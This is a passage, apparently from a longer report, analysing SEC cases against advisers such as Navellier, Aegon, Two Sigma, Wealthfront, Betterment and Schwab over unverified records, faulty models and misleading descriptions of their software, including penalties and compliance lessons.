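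In April 2011 Navellier looked for the confirmations and found that the firm had none. "Any idiot can make up numbers on a spreadsheet!" he wrote to his staff. He told an employee to take his name off as many AlphaSector documents as she could. In August he wrote that the product "continues to smell like FRAUD". From that month until well into 2012, his firm distributed marketing materials stating that real money had followed the strategy since 2001. In 2013 he sold the business to F-Squared for $14 million and wrote to clients that the only material change would be the strategies' names.

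Navellier told the court that he had made up his accusations because he was jealous of Present and wanted to frighten his marketers into selling his own strategies instead. The court called this a "post hoc rationalization". He also argued that the SEC had not proved the record false, but F-Squared had already admitted that it was, and Navellier's side had conceded that it lacked the information to know.

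The First Circuit upheld a judgment, entered without a trial, against Navellier and his firm under sections 206(1) and 206(2). Navellier may never have known for certain that the record was false, but he knew that nobody had verified it, and he suspected fraud. The court held that publishing it anyway was reckless enough to count as scienter. It called publishing a statement while knowing facts that suggest it is inaccurate "classic evidence of scienter". The firm could have stayed within the law by dropping the claim about live trading and telling clients that it could not verify the figures.

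The evidence was unusually strong, so the decision doesn't settle how much doubt is enough for liability. SEC examiners had written to the firm in 1999, 2003 and 2007 about back-tests it had not clearly labelled, and Navellier had repeatedly put his suspicions in writing. A manager who has heard one analyst's unconfirmed worry would be a harder case, as would an AI developer that knows only its model's average error rate.

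Navellier also argued that the old record was not material. One adviser who had recommended the strategy testified that he didn't care about back-testing. The court said a reasonable investor would care, because a back-tested record is a poorer guide to risk than real trades. It also treated Navellier's own alarm as evidence that the record was material.

### Disgorgement when clients made money

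The trial court ordered Navellier and his firm to pay $22,734,487 in disgorgement, even though their AlphaSector clients had made a profit. That sum was $22,775,867 in advisory fees plus the $14 million sale price, minus $14,041,380 in legitimate expenses. The court also ordered $6,635,403 in interest and imposed penalties of $2 million on the firm and $500,000 on Navellier. He was liable for the disgorgement together with the firm because he ran it, owned most of it and had broken his own duty to its clients.

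He argued that clients who lose nothing are not victims, a view the Second Circuit had adopted in another case in 2023. The First Circuit disagreed because disgorgement depends on the wrongdoer's gain and the false statements had induced clients to pay fees. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Supreme Court Skips Firm's Challenge to SEC Disgorgement Power* (2025).

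A year later, in a separate case, *Sripetch v. SEC*, the Supreme Court held unanimously that the SEC can obtain disgorgement without proving that investors lost money (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*). The First Circuit's view is now the rule nationwide, so a firm that misdescribes its software may have to give up its profits even if its investors earned good returns.

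The SEC must still connect those profits to the violation. In April 2025 the First Circuit threw out a judgment of about $93 million against Commonwealth, an adviser that the SEC had accused of not disclosing a conflict of interest. The SEC had argued that at least some clients would have moved to cheaper funds if they had known about the conflict. The court found this too weak a basis for taking all of the firm's revenue from the arrangement, according to Venable's *SEC Must Return $93 Million Penalty, First Circuit Says* (2025). The court also reaffirmed that materiality is usually a question for a jury. The two decisions are compatible if the relevant difference is that Navellier's clients had bought the product that the false statements advertised, whereas many of Commonwealth's clients might have kept their funds even if they had known about the conflict.

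### Untested models at Aegon and Transamerica

In 2010 AEGON USA Investment Management asked an analyst to build models to allocate clients' money. He had just earned an MBA, had never managed a portfolio and had no formal training in financial modelling. From 2011 Aegon and three sister companies under the Transamerica name used his models to run 15 funds and portfolios, as well as individual clients' accounts. They marketed the approach as "emotionless" and told brokers that it limited the potential for human error.

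The SEC's *In the Matter of AEGON USA Investment Management, LLC* (2018) describes internal warnings about Aegon's models. In autumn 2011 internal auditors found that the firm had no formal controls to make sure its models worked. An employee in the risk department objected that launching a fund before anyone had validated its model put "the cart before the horse". Aegon launched the fund anyway, and within three days reviewers discovered that the model's allocations did not add up to 100 percent. Aegon corrected the error but did not begin a full validation until the summer of 2013.

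Aegon and its reviewers found more than 50 errors. Some were whole numbers that the analyst had meant to be percentages, much the same mistake as at AXA Rosenberg. Aegon concluded that one model was not fit for use and abandoned it in September 2013, without telling investors or the fund's board. In March 2014 Transamerica Asset Management, which already knew about the errors, revised the prospectuses to state that the funds "may" use a quantitative model. The prospectuses had never mentioned models before, and by then Aegon had abandoned its models or was largely ignoring them. The boards asked for information that spring as part of their annual review of the firms' contracts, but Transamerica Asset Management still did not tell them.

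The SEC reasoned that advertising a fund as model-driven "necessarily implied that the models worked as intended". On that view, a firm can mislead clients before it finds any errors, because it has implied something it never checked. Before the summer of 2013, a warning that the models were new and unvalidated would have done much to correct that implication. After that, the firms knew about specific errors, and a general warning would not have been enough.

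Like Rosenberg, Aegon had discovered that its models were faulty and kept quiet. Yet the SEC relied on antifraud provisions that require only negligence, including sections 206(2) and 206(4), and did not charge section 206(1). It gave no reason, though the firms had cooperated substantially and knowledge of the errors had spread slowly from one company to the next, reaching the last in August 2014. The parties negotiated the charges, so the order does not show that nobody at Aegon was reckless. The SEC still called the violations willful under the *Wonsover* definition, eight months before the *Robare* decision.

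Despite the lesser charges, the four companies paid $97.6 million, all of it for investors, according to the SEC's *Transamerica Entities to Pay $97 Million to Investors* (2018). Their penalties came to $36.3 million, more than those of AXA Rosenberg and F-Squared combined. State of mind mattered more for individuals. Bradley Beman, Aegon's global chief investment officer, paid $65,000 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure the models worked and for contributing to compliance failures. Kevin Giles, its director of new initiatives, paid $25,000 for his part in those failures. Rosenberg, who had ordered others to hide an error, paid $2.5 million and lost his career in the industry.

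### Two Sigma's unrepaired weaknesses

In January 2025, Two Sigma, a large quantitative investment manager in New York, settled SEC charges that it had breached its fiduciary duties by failing for years to reasonably address known vulnerabilities in its models (SEC, 2025). The SEC also charged it with compliance and supervisory failures and, separately, with violating the agency's whistleblower protection rule. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to affected funds and accounts during the investigation and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

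The SEC's charge over Two Sigma's models went further than the one against Rosenberg, who had hidden an error and delayed its repair. The SEC accused Two Sigma of failing to deal with a weakness that might cause harm. An adviser's duty of care can therefore require it to fix a known problem as well as describe its software accurately. Because Two Sigma settled, no court has ruled on how quickly an adviser must act or how serious the weakness must be.

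In September 2025 the SEC sued Jian Wu, who had built models at Two Sigma, alleging that he secretly manipulated at least fourteen of them between November 2021 and August 2023 to increase his own pay (SEC, *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers*, 2025). Federal prosecutors in New York filed criminal charges the same day and described Wu as a fugitive, according to the law firm Foley's *Parallel SEC-Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025). The SEC pursued Wu for what he allegedly did to the models himself, whereas Michael Gent, who built Recurrence, was not liable for AVCO's advertisements. Even if Wu deceived Two Sigma as alleged, the firm was still responsible for supervising him.

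| Case | What was known, and by whom | What clients heard | Standard applied | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXA Rosenberg, 2011 | Rosenberg knew of the coding error from June 2009 | Markets caused the losses; risk controls worked | For Rosenberg, scienter and negligence: sections 206(1) and 206(2) | Firms: $217 million repaid, $25 million penalty. Rosenberg: $2.5 million and a bar |
| F-Squared, 2014 | An employee alerted Present to the timing mistake in 2008; Present had no proof of real trades | Real money had followed the strategy since 2001 | Recklessness: section 206(1), among others | $30 million disgorgement, $5 million penalty |
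| Navellier, 2024 | Navellier knew the record was unverified and suspected fraud | The same claim | Recklessness: section 206(1); negligence: section 206(2) | $22.7 million disgorgement plus interest, $2.5 million in penalties |
| Aegon and Transamerica, 2018 | Aegon knew the models were untested from 2011 and faulty from 2013 | Models ran the funds | Negligence: sections 206(2) and 206(4), among others | $97.6 million in total; two executives paid $90,000 |
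| Two Sigma, 2025 | The firm knew of weaknesses in its models | The charge concerned failure to repair | Breach of fiduciary duty | $165 million repaid, $90 million in penalties |

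## Robo-advisers whose software did not do what they said, 2016 to 2023

Unlike AXA Rosenberg, which managed money for institutions, robo-advisers sold automated portfolios to the public, sometimes to people with only a few hundred dollars to invest. In 2016 American regulators began to explain what they expected of the software.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises American brokers, published a report on digital advice tools that March. The report created no new legal duties, but FINRA told brokers to "govern and supervise the algorithms" in their tools, according to Financial Planning's *FINRA Vows Keen Oversight of Digital Advice Tools*. FINRA wanted firms to assess a tool's method and data at the start and keep testing it afterwards, according to PLANADVISER's *FINRA Gives Tips for Robos*.

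Massachusetts's securities regulator was more hostile. On 1 April 2016 it took the position that fully automated advisers "may be inherently unable to act as fiduciaries", according to Reuters' *Validity of robo advisers questioned by Massachusetts regulator* (2016). It objected to firms that learned too little about their customers and disclaimed most of their fiduciary duty. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that the policy covered only firms that registered with the state, which planned to judge each one separately. The policy probably applied to few robo-advisers, because an SEC exemption lets even small firms register federally if they advise only through an interactive website.

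The SEC's staff accepted that robo-advisers could be fiduciaries. In guidance of 23 February 2017, they suggested how such firms could meet their duties, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. One suggestion was to tell clients that an algorithm manages their accounts and what it does, according to Carlton Fields' *SEC Guidance Seeks Enhanced Disclosures by Robo-Advisers*. A firm that follows this advice has to describe its software in some detail and keep the description accurate as the software changes.

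The SEC's staff examined a group of robo-advisers and published the results in *Observations from Examinations of Advisers that Provide Electronic Investment Advice* (2021). Nearly all of the firms received a deficiency letter, which lists the points on which an adviser falls short, according to Seward & Kissel's *SEC Division of Examinations Staff Issues Risk Alert for Advisers*. Many had no procedures for checking that their algorithms worked as intended or rebalanced accounts as disclosed, according to CSS's *SEC Staff Issues Risk Alert on Robo-Advisers*. By then the SEC had already brought its first two cases against robo-advisers, both on 21 December 2018.

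### Wealthfront's promise to watch every account

The better known of the two concerned Wealthfront's tax-loss harvesting. This means selling an investment that has fallen in value so that the client can set the loss against other gains or income and pay less tax that year. The software then buys something similar to keep the client's money in the market. The law firm Perkins Coie explained that under US tax law, if the client buys the same security within 30 days before or after the sale, the transaction is a "wash sale" and the loss is deferred.

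Suppose a client paid $10,000 for a fund that is now worth $9,000. The software sells it, and at a tax rate of 30 percent the $1,000 loss would save her $300. Two weeks later she changes her risk setting, and the software rebalances her investments to match, buying back the same fund in the process. She can no longer use the loss this year, so the $300 of tax relief is deferred, typically until she sells the new shares. If she could have earned 5 percent on that money, each year of delay costs her $15.

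Wealthfront wrote in its white paper that it monitored "all the accounts it manages for each client" to avoid any transaction that might trigger a wash sale. The SEC found that the software was not programmed to do this, and that wash sales "could occur, or were permitted" when Wealthfront rebalanced a portfolio or a client directed a trade. The SEC faulted the white paper's description of the software and identified no bug in the code. The word "permitted" suggests that the code worked roughly as its designers intended.

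At least 31 percent of the accounts enrolled in Wealthfront's tax-loss harvesting had some wash sales while the false statement was up. But wash sales made up about 2.3 percent of the losses harvested for clients from 2014 to 2016, a period that leaves out more than a year of the false statement and includes seven months after it ended. Wash sales were therefore common across accounts but small in most of them.

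Wealthfront's claim was false from the day it was published, because the software did not do what the firm said it did. It would have been false even if, by luck, no client had ever had a wash sale, so the low rate of wash sales did not make it true. The words "all" and "any" also left the firm no room for exceptions. A firm that did monitor every account, but missed a rare wash sale because of a fault it had no reason to suspect, would have a much better defence.

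Wealthfront could easily have described the risk of wash sales accurately. InvestmentNews' *SEC charges Wealthfront and second robo-adviser for false disclosures* (2018) reports that, after settling, the company explained that events outside its harvesting trades, such as a withdrawal or a change of risk score, could trigger a wash sale. If the white paper had included that explanation instead of the promise, the SEC would have had little to object to on this point.

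The SEC found that, for the whole period, Wealthfront had no adequate written procedures for confirming that its statements about wash sales matched its practice. The SEC treated this as a separate violation, under the rule on written compliance policies. For a firm whose product is software, that rule amounts to a duty to check its statements against its code.

The case also covered Wealthfront's marketing. The firm retweeted praise from its own employees and investors without disclosing their interest, and it paid bloggers about $97,000, without the required disclosures, for bringing in clients. In its Form ADV of February 2015, Wealthfront promised to tell clients if it used paid solicitors, though it was already using them. The finding that Wealthfront willfully misstated facts in an SEC filing probably rests on this promise, because the white paper was not a filing. Wealthfront paid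 $250,000 and had to send every client the full order.

### Wahed Invest promised a service it did not perform

Wahed Invest, a New York robo-adviser, offered portfolios that comply with Islamic law. From September 2018 to July 2019 it told clients that it "continuously monitors and periodically rebalances" their portfolios. It advertised "Zero Rebalancing Fees" and explained on its website when rebalancing took place. But the firm had no rebalancing policy, written or verbal, and rebalanced no accounts in those months, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wahed Invest LLC* (2022).

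Wealthfront's software did part of what the firm claimed, but Wahed's promised rebalancing did not happen. Wahed had also announced two of its own funds that did not exist. Its clients held individual shares instead, but could have wrongly believed that their money had the legal protections of a registered fund. Both firms made false statements. The SEC's findings do not establish whether anyone had asked Wahed's engineers to build a rebalancing function, so it is unclear whether the code was also faulty.

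In July 2019 Wahed launched a real exchange-traded fund and moved more than $13 million of clients' money into it. The firm would earn extra fees from some of those accounts, and the money made the new fund more attractive to outside investors. Wahed disclosed the conflict only after the transfer. It then emailed clients about the fund twice in August without mentioning any conflict.

Wahed lacked adequate written procedures for its marketing claims about its own practices, so it had no reliable check on whether rebalancing took place. The firm later moved its marketing department to the United States, where the chief compliance officer could supervise it more closely. Adam Aderton, an SEC enforcement official, said advisers need procedures to keep them "from deviating from [their] claimed investment process", according to Fintech News Malaysia.

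The SEC applied this duty even where it had not found a false statement. Wahed gave each client an annual "purification" report, which calculated how much investment income came from sources that Islamic law forbids and should therefore go to charity. The SEC objected that the firm had no written policy on how to calculate these figures, though it did not find any of them wrong. An adviser can therefore breach the compliance rule by failing to set up a check, even if the check would have found no error.

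Wahed paid $300,000 and agreed to hire an independent compliance consultant, according to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *Robo-Adviser Sanctioned for Compliance Failures, Non-Adherence to Investment Process* (2022). Wahed also made the false promise to rebalance in its Form ADV, but the SEC did not charge it under section 207, which it had used against Wealthfront. The SEC gave no reason, but after *Robare*, which was decided between the two cases, a section 207 charge would have required proof that someone at Wahed meant to mislead.

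### Betterment changed the code and left the text

Betterment's case is the most instructive of these because the firm made several different mistakes with one product. Like Wealthfront, it used software to harvest tax losses. The software originally scanned each client's account every trading day. In January 2016, Betterment was struggling with the volume of clients' trades, so it split clients into two groups and scanned each group on alternate days. It did not analyse how this would affect clients or tell them about the change.

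A year later, a post on the company's website still said that the program scanned portfolios daily. The white paper said the same until April 2019 and included hypothetical returns that assumed daily scans. Whenever the program made a trade, Betterment emailed the client that the service "works hard for you automatically, every day". The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) puts the loss at about $1.9 million in potential tax benefits across about 25,000 clients, an average of about $76 each.

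The second problem began in September 2017, when Betterment let clients combine its own portfolios with portfolios from other managers. If both portfolios held the same fund, selling it in one while buying it in the other could cause a wash sale, so Betterment blocked harvesting where certain overlaps existed. The precaution was sensible and similar to the one Wealthfront had claimed to take, but clients did not know that choosing two portfolios could reduce their tax savings. One disclosure suggested that harvesting would continue as before. Clients lost about $1 million in potential benefits across at least 3,200 accounts.

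Two coding errors cost each affected client more. From April 2016, an error in the connection between two databases switched off tax-loss harvesting in at least 150 accounts whose owners had turned it on. A separate error did the same to more than 600 joint trust accounts from November 2015. Together, the errors cost clients about $1.1 million across at least 700 accounts, or roughly $1,570 per account. Betterment found neither error through its own checks. It learned of the trust-account error through a client's question in June 2018 and of the other through an outside adviser's question in January 2019.

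Betterment repaired both faults quickly once it knew of them, but it was much less careful about telling clients. The database fault had lasted almost three years, yet the firm emailed affected clients that the fault "may have caused your account to miss some efficient harvesting opportunities in 2018". It credited some of them a total of about $28,600, for 2018 only. It told no other client about the trust-account fault because it had wrongly concluded that nobody had lost anything. When the outside adviser asked why its clients' accounts showed so little harvesting, Betterment credited those accounts about $9,000 but paid nothing to other clients with the same problem.

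Betterment's alternate-day scans and its block on overlapping funds were deliberate design choices. The SEC faulted the firm for describing them wrongly or not at all, but did not object to running the service that way. Only the two coding errors were defects in the software itself.

In July 2018 Betterment added a sentence to its client contract stating that it "makes no guarantees regarding the frequency and/or timing" of harvests. It did not notify existing clients. The contract at the time allowed changes without notice and left clients to check the website for them, but the SEC found that making material changes this way breached the firm's fiduciary duty. Even with proper notice, the new sentence would have been a poor correction, because Betterment was still telling people that it scanned their accounts every day. A client who read both statements could reasonably conclude that the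 daily scans would happen but might find nothing to sell.

Unlike Wealthfront, Betterment eventually made someone responsible for comparing its disclosures with its software. In July 2017 it adopted a policy requiring the chief compliance officer, or a designee, to decide whether each software change called for new disclosures. Two months later it introduced the block on overlapping funds, but its disclosures did not mention the block until January 2019. The SEC attributed this partly to poor communication between the compliance staff who reviewed the disclosures and the engineers who changed the algorithms. Until April 2021 the firm had no adequate procedures to make sure the two groups talked to each other. Since then it has required an annual review that involves both groups and has given engineers more detailed guidance on when to consult the lawyers.

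This remedy is the most worth copying from these cases. A compliance officer who cannot read code cannot tell when a white paper has gone out of date, and an engineer who changes a scanning schedule may never have read the white paper.

### Invented comparisons at Hedgeable and Titan

Hedgeable, the other firm the SEC charged in December 2018, managed only about $81 million in March of that year. From at least 2016 until April 2017, it published a "Robo-Index" that compared its clients' returns with those of two competitors. According to the index, Hedgeable's clients earned 4.2 percent a year in 2014 and 2015, while the competitors' clients lost 0.53 percent a year.

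The SEC's *In the Matter of Hedgeable, Inc* (2018) describes defects in almost every part of the firm's comparison with its competitors. Hedgeable's own figure came from 22 accounts in 2014 and 38 in 2015, and left out 1,104 others. The firm had disclosed that it counted only accounts invested for a full calendar year, but not that this rule excluded more than 96 percent of its clients. Clients who stay all year are more likely to be the ones whose accounts did well, so the rule made Hedgeable's performance look better. Hedgeable had no real performance data for the competitors. It estimated their returns after going through their sign-up processes to see which portfolios they offered, and it failed to follow one competitor's later changes.

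Hedgeable then presented two-year totals as annual rates. Even by its own flawed method, its annual return was 2.07 percent and its competitors' was a loss of 0.266 percent. Correcting this mistake alone would have cut the advertised gap from 4.7 percentage points to 2.3.

Hedgeable's text and the calculations behind it were wrong, but its trading software was not at issue. The firm required its compliance chief to approve written communications to investors, but he did not review social media posts because he did not know that they counted as marketing. The SEC pointed out that digital media were the core of the business. Hedgeable paid $80,000 and was already closing its advisory business by the time of the order.

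Titan, which offered its services only through a mobile app, advertised an "annualized return" of 2,700 percent for a cryptocurrency strategy in 2021. The figure came from a hypothetical account with no real trades, which had gained 21 percent in three weeks. Titan made the absurd assumption that the gain would repeat every three weeks for a year. Compounding 21 percent a little over 17 times turns $1 into about $27, which roughly matches the advertised return.

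The SEC's marketing rule allows an adviser to advertise hypothetical returns only if it gives the intended audience enough information to understand the assumptions and risks. Titan put its caveats behind links labelled "Disclosures" and "Track Record", according to Mayer Brown's *US SEC Brings First "Marketing Rule" Action* (2023). The SEC objected that they were not "as clear and prominent" as the 2,700 percent figure. AVCO had made a similar mistake in the 1990s when it printed its warning on the order form, away from its profit figures. Moving Titan's caveats next to the headline figure would not have been enough, because they said only that the calculation used "short-term results", not that it used three weeks.

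Titan was required to have procedures to ensure that its hypothetical returns met the rule, and the SEC found them inadequate. As at Hedgeable, the problem was in the text rather than the trading software. The SEC also charged Titan over other matters, including a contract clause that might mislead ordinary clients into thinking they could not sue. Titan paid an $850,000 penalty and gave up $192,454 including interest. It was the first firm charged under the current marketing rule, but the compliance consultant Amy Lynch thought the older antifraud provisions would probably have covered its conduct anyway, according to InvestmentNews' *Titan hit with $1 million penalty in 'perfect compliance cocktail'*.

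### Small penalties and slight harm

The SEC relied on section 206(2), section 206(4) or both, so it did not need to show that anyone at these firms intended to deceive. Each false statement could have arisen without such intent, for example if a marketing writer simplified an engineer's explanation, or an engineer changed a setting without telling the marketing department. The SEC charged the firms but no individual employees.

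Such mistakes may not have deserved a federal fraud case. Wealthfront suggested that they had barely mattered, calculating that wash sales had reduced the average client's annual harvesting yield from 5.8 percent to 5.67 percent, InvestmentNews reported. If those percentages refer to the value of the account, a client with $100,000 harvested $130 less in losses each year. At a 30 percent tax rate, this delayed $39 of tax relief.

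Others could object that the penalties were too small to deter anyone. The table compares each penalty with the firm's client assets, as stated in the SEC's order. Hedgeable's asset figure is from March 2018, and by that September the firm no longer managed any client money.

| Firm | Client assets | Penalty | Penalty per $1 million of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront, 2018 | $11 billion | $250,000 | $23 |
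| Hedgeable, 2018 | $81 million | $80,000 | $990 |
| Wahed Invest, 2022 | $147 million | $300,000 | $2,040 |
| Betterment, 2023 | $33.8 billion | $9 million | $270 |

By this measure the two small firms paid far more heavily than Wealthfront, which could have treated $250,000 as a minor business expense. Betterment's penalty was more substantial, at more than twice the $4 million in tax benefits that clients had lost, and it went into a fund to compensate them.

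SEC officials defended the cases on grounds of equal treatment and openness, without arguing that the harm was large. When the agency announced the first two cases, C. Dabney O'Riordan of its enforcement division said that all advisers must take their legal obligations seriously "regardless of their format" (SEC, 2018). On Betterment, Antonia Apps, who directed the New York office, said robo-advisers must be open about their services and "upfront about any material changes" (SEC, 2023). In these statements, neither official explained how the SEC set the penalties.

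Of the five firms, Wealthfront had the strongest argument that the harm was slight. In court, it could have argued that a 2.3 percent shortfall was not material, much as the court in *Steadman* doubted that investors care about a penny a share. The SEC could have answered that clients chose the service partly for its tax benefits and that nearly a third of accounts were affected. All five firms settled, so no court has decided whether a promise is legally misleading when it fails this rarely and clients lose this little money.

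An average is also a poor measure of harm to the clients who fared worst. Most of Betterment's clients lost little or nothing, but the owners of 700 accounts had switched on a service that never ran. And lost tax benefits do not measure the effect on people who were choosing between providers. While Betterment was scanning accounts half as often as it claimed, it said on one of its webpages that its service could cut readers' taxes "better than other automated tax harvesting tools".

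The SEC obtained a far larger penalty in a robo-adviser case that involved a conflict of interest. In June 2022 three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay a $135 million penalty and $52 million in disgorgement, according to Orrick's *SEC settles allegations regarding robo-adviser service* (2022).

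## Schwab's undisclosed conflict over cash, 2015 to 2023

Charles Schwab misled clients about why its robo-adviser kept so much of their money in cash, though they could see what the software had bought for them. The software did what Schwab's managers wanted, and the SEC identified no fault in the code.

The service, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, opened in March 2015. A new client answered an online questionnaire about her goals, time horizon and attitude to risk. The software proposed a mix of exchange-traded funds plus a set share of cash, and she approved it. The software then monitored the account daily and rebalanced it when the mix drifted. She could choose a different portfolio, but every portfolio held some cash.

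Schwab charged no advisory fee. It put the cash in its own bank, which lent the money at a higher rate than it paid clients and kept the difference. Schwab also earned fees on its own funds, but analysts at the brokerage Raymond James expected the cash to bring in much more. Scott+Scott's *Barbiero et al v. Charles Schwab Investment Advisory, Inc* (2021), the complaint in a later class action, quotes the analysts' report.

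According to the SEC's findings, as summarised in *SEC Brings Robo-Adviser Case Against Charles Schwab for Misleading Clients* (Bergen, Bednar and Shamailova of Cleary Gottlieb, 2022), Schwab's management decided that cash would average 12.5 percent of clients' assets so that the company could do without an advisory fee. The most aggressive portfolio held 6 percent in cash and the most conservative held 29.4 percent. Management chose these figures so that Schwab's bank would earn a minimum amount of revenue, according to ThinkAdvisor (2022).

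The portfolio team then applied modern portfolio theory, a method for finding the mix of assets with the highest expected return at a given level of risk, and treated the cash share as a constraint. Suppose that an unconstrained search would put 4 percent of a client's money in cash, but management insists on 12.5 percent. The team can still find the best portfolio with 12.5 percent in cash, but it can't be better than the result of the unconstrained search, which included all those portfolios too. The two results are equally good only if 12.5 percent is also an ideal amount. Schwab's own analyses indicated that under most market conditions, clients would earn less money for the same risk because of the cash, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022).

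### A candid brochure, rewritten in two days

Schwab first told clients something close to the truth. Before the launch, one of its subsidiaries published a Form ADV brochure explaining that the cash share was high because clients paid no advisory fee. According to Bergen and colleagues, the brochure also stated that Schwab had a conflict of interest in setting the cash share, that the conflict would result in a higher share, and that holding more cash could hurt returns in a rising market.

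Two critical articles appeared on 18 February 2015. The Cleary lawyers cite one of them, *Schwab tells the SEC its robo-advisor has a 30 basis-point fee* (Shidler, 2015), in the trade publication RIABiz, as an example of the criticism. (Thirty basis points is 0.3 percent.) A Schwab spokesperson replied in the comments that 30 percent in cash was "the extreme end of a continuum" and would suit a parent who needed the money for college in a few years. This was a reasonable defence of holding cash, but it didn't address how Schwab had chosen the amount.

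By 20 February Schwab had a new brochure, which no longer explained that the conflict would lead to more cash. Instead, it made three statements that the SEC later found misleading.

Schwab now wrote that it set the cash share using a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" designed to balance performance and risk. The methodology existed, but the team applied it after management had already set the cash share.

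Schwab also wrote that the cash "can affect both the risk profile and the performance of a portfolio". This was literally true, but it left out the direction of the effect. Schwab's analyses showed that cash would lower returns whenever other assets, such as shares, did better.

Finally, Schwab called the conflict of interest "potential" and claimed to mitigate it by using modern portfolio theory to seek an "optimal" return. The conflict was real, because the bank's revenue target had already determined the cash share. The theory could not mitigate it, since the team had to work around that share. Robare had similarly used "may" to describe payments it was already receiving.

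The new brochure still disclosed that Schwab's bank earned more when clients held more cash and received less interest on it. A careful reader could work out that Schwab profited from the cash, but not that Schwab had chosen the amount of cash in order to make a profit. The brochure gave a different reason for the amount.

The timing suggests that someone at Schwab understood how unattractive the first version was. It does not prove an intent to deceive, and the SEC did not charge Schwab with that. After the service opened, Schwab also advertised it as having "no hidden fees".

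### What the cash cost a client

If cash at Schwab's bank earned 2.4 percentage points a year less than other low-risk assets, a client with $100,000 and the average 12.5 percent in cash would give up $300 a year on that $12,500. She would give up $144 in the most aggressive portfolio, with 6 percent in cash, and about $706 in the most conservative, with 29.4 percent. Many robo-advisers charged about 0.25 percent a year, or $250 on the same account. Schwab advertised its service as free, but the most conservative portfolio would cost her nearly three times that fee.

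Whether Schwab's service costs more than a 0.25 percent fee depends on the gap between the interest on the cash and what the money would otherwise have earned. The service costs more once that gap exceeds 2 points with 12.5 percent in cash, or 0.85 points with 29.4 percent in cash.

In 2015 people disagreed widely about what to compare the cash with. David Koenig, a vice president at one of the Schwab subsidiaries that the SEC later charged, defended the cash in InvestmentNews' *Charles Schwab makes its case for using cash in its automated portfolios* (2015). He compared it with government debt that matures within about a year, which Schwab expected to earn only 0.19 percentage points more. A fund holding such debt would charge about 0.15 percent, which would use up most of that difference. Koenig concluded that rivals' fees, not the cash, reduced returns.

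Kashner (2015), in *Cash Not King In Robo Portfolios*, thought the cash mostly replaced bonds. She used the 3.21 percent yield on Wealthfront's bond funds to estimate the income clients gave up, which came to about 0.33 percent of the portfolio a year if 10.5 percent was in cash. She acknowledged that this was not a like-for-like comparison, because bonds carry risks that cash does not.

| Assumed gap | 6% cash | 12.5% cash | 29.4% cash |
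|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 points (Koenig, before fund costs) | $11 | $24 | $56 |
| 2.4 points (illustration) | $144 | $300 | $706 |
| 3.21 points (Kashner) | $193 | $401 | $944 |

The table shows the yearly cost on $100,000. Kashner also pointed out that a client could not rely on the cash in her account for emergencies, because if she withdrew it, the software would sell some of her other investments to restore the cash share.

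Adam Nash, then chief executive of Wealthfront, made a much larger claim. He calculated that a 25-year-old saving a tenth of a $65,000 salary could miss out on $138,000 by retirement because of a 6 percent cash share, according to InvestmentNews' *Wealthfront CEO accuses Schwab of deceiving investors with 'free' new robo* (2015). Koenig rightly objected to calculations that spread the cash across the rest of a portfolio, because they compare a safer portfolio with a riskier one. His objection does not apply to the SEC's finding, because the SEC compared returns at the same level of risk.

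The class action complaint has a similar weakness. It compares the clients' cash with stock indexes, and lists S&P 500 gains of 13.07, 17.35, 18.74 and 31.22 percent for the four quarters of 2019. Those look like running totals for the year, since separate quarterly gains of that size would have more than doubled the index. The complaint also quotes a more careful estimate by the research firm Backend Benchmarking, which calculated that clients would have gained $531 million more over the six years to June 2021 if they had paid a 0.30 percent fee and held the portfolio's bond funds instead of cash.

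By 2021 Schwab offered a rebate that capped its revenue from the cash at 0.3 percent of client assets, according to InvestmentNews' *Schwab’s $200 million charge points toward conflicts with cash spreads*. That revenue depends on what Schwab's bank earns by lending the cash. A client's loss depends instead on what the cash would have earned elsewhere, so the cap does not limit it.

### The 2022 order

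On 13 June 2022 the SEC charged three Schwab subsidiaries, which settled without admitting or denying its findings. The SEC found that all three, two acting as advisers and one a brokerage that ran the advertisements, had violated section 206(4) and the rule on written compliance policies. It found that the two advisers had also violated section 206(2). These charges require only negligence, although Gurbir Grewal, the SEC's head of enforcement, called the conduct "egregious" and said the company had set the amount of cash in the portfolios "by how much money the company wanted to make".

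The subsidiaries gave up $45.9 million in profit from the cash and paid $5.6 million in interest and a $135 million penalty, about $187 million in total. The penalty was almost three times the profit. Schwab managed $53.7 billion in the program at the end of 2020, so the penalty was about $2,500 for each $1 million managed, roughly nine times Betterment's rate. Michael Kitces, who writes about the advice business, calculated that a robo-adviser charging a typical fee would have to manage about $75 billion to earn $187 million in a year, ThinkAdvisor reported.

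Schwab defended the product in *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC*. The company said it was proud to let investors avoid an advisory fee in return for holding some cash, and wrote that "we do not hide the fact that our firm generates revenue". It also pointed out that the SEC had acknowledged in its order that Schwab had dealt with the problems years earlier.

Schwab's defence is largely correct, but it misses the main problem with the brochure. Although Schwab told clients that its bank earned money on their cash, it hid that this income influenced their portfolios. An account of how an algorithm works can be accurate at every step and still mislead if it omits the goal that the owner built in. Schwab's portfolio team may well have followed a disciplined method, but a client who read about the method would naturally assume that it had determined how much cash she held.

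A conflict like this is hard to find by inspecting software. If lawyers and engineers had reviewed Schwab's brochure together, as Betterment's now do, they might have found a standard optimisation method with a cash share as one of its inputs, and concluded that the brochure was accurate. Management had chosen that share for reasons that were not in the code. To find the conflict, a reviewer would have to ask who chose each fixed input and whether the firm earned more from one value than another. A reviewer would have to ask the same questions about an AI assistant whose owner earned commissions on the products it recommended.

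As Bergen and colleagues noted, the SEC did not allege that the cash allocations themselves were wrongful. Schwab could probably have offered the same portfolios if it had kept its first brochure or, better, told clients plainly that it set the allocations to earn its bank a minimum revenue and expected them to lower returns in most markets. It is less clear that disclosure should be enough, because an adviser must also give advice in the client's best interest, and Schwab's own analyses showed that clients could usually have done better at the same risk. Schwab could answer that those clients would then have had to pay a fee, which might have cost them about as much as the lost returns. The case settled on disclosure, so no court considered that argument.

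### Why the clients' lawsuit failed

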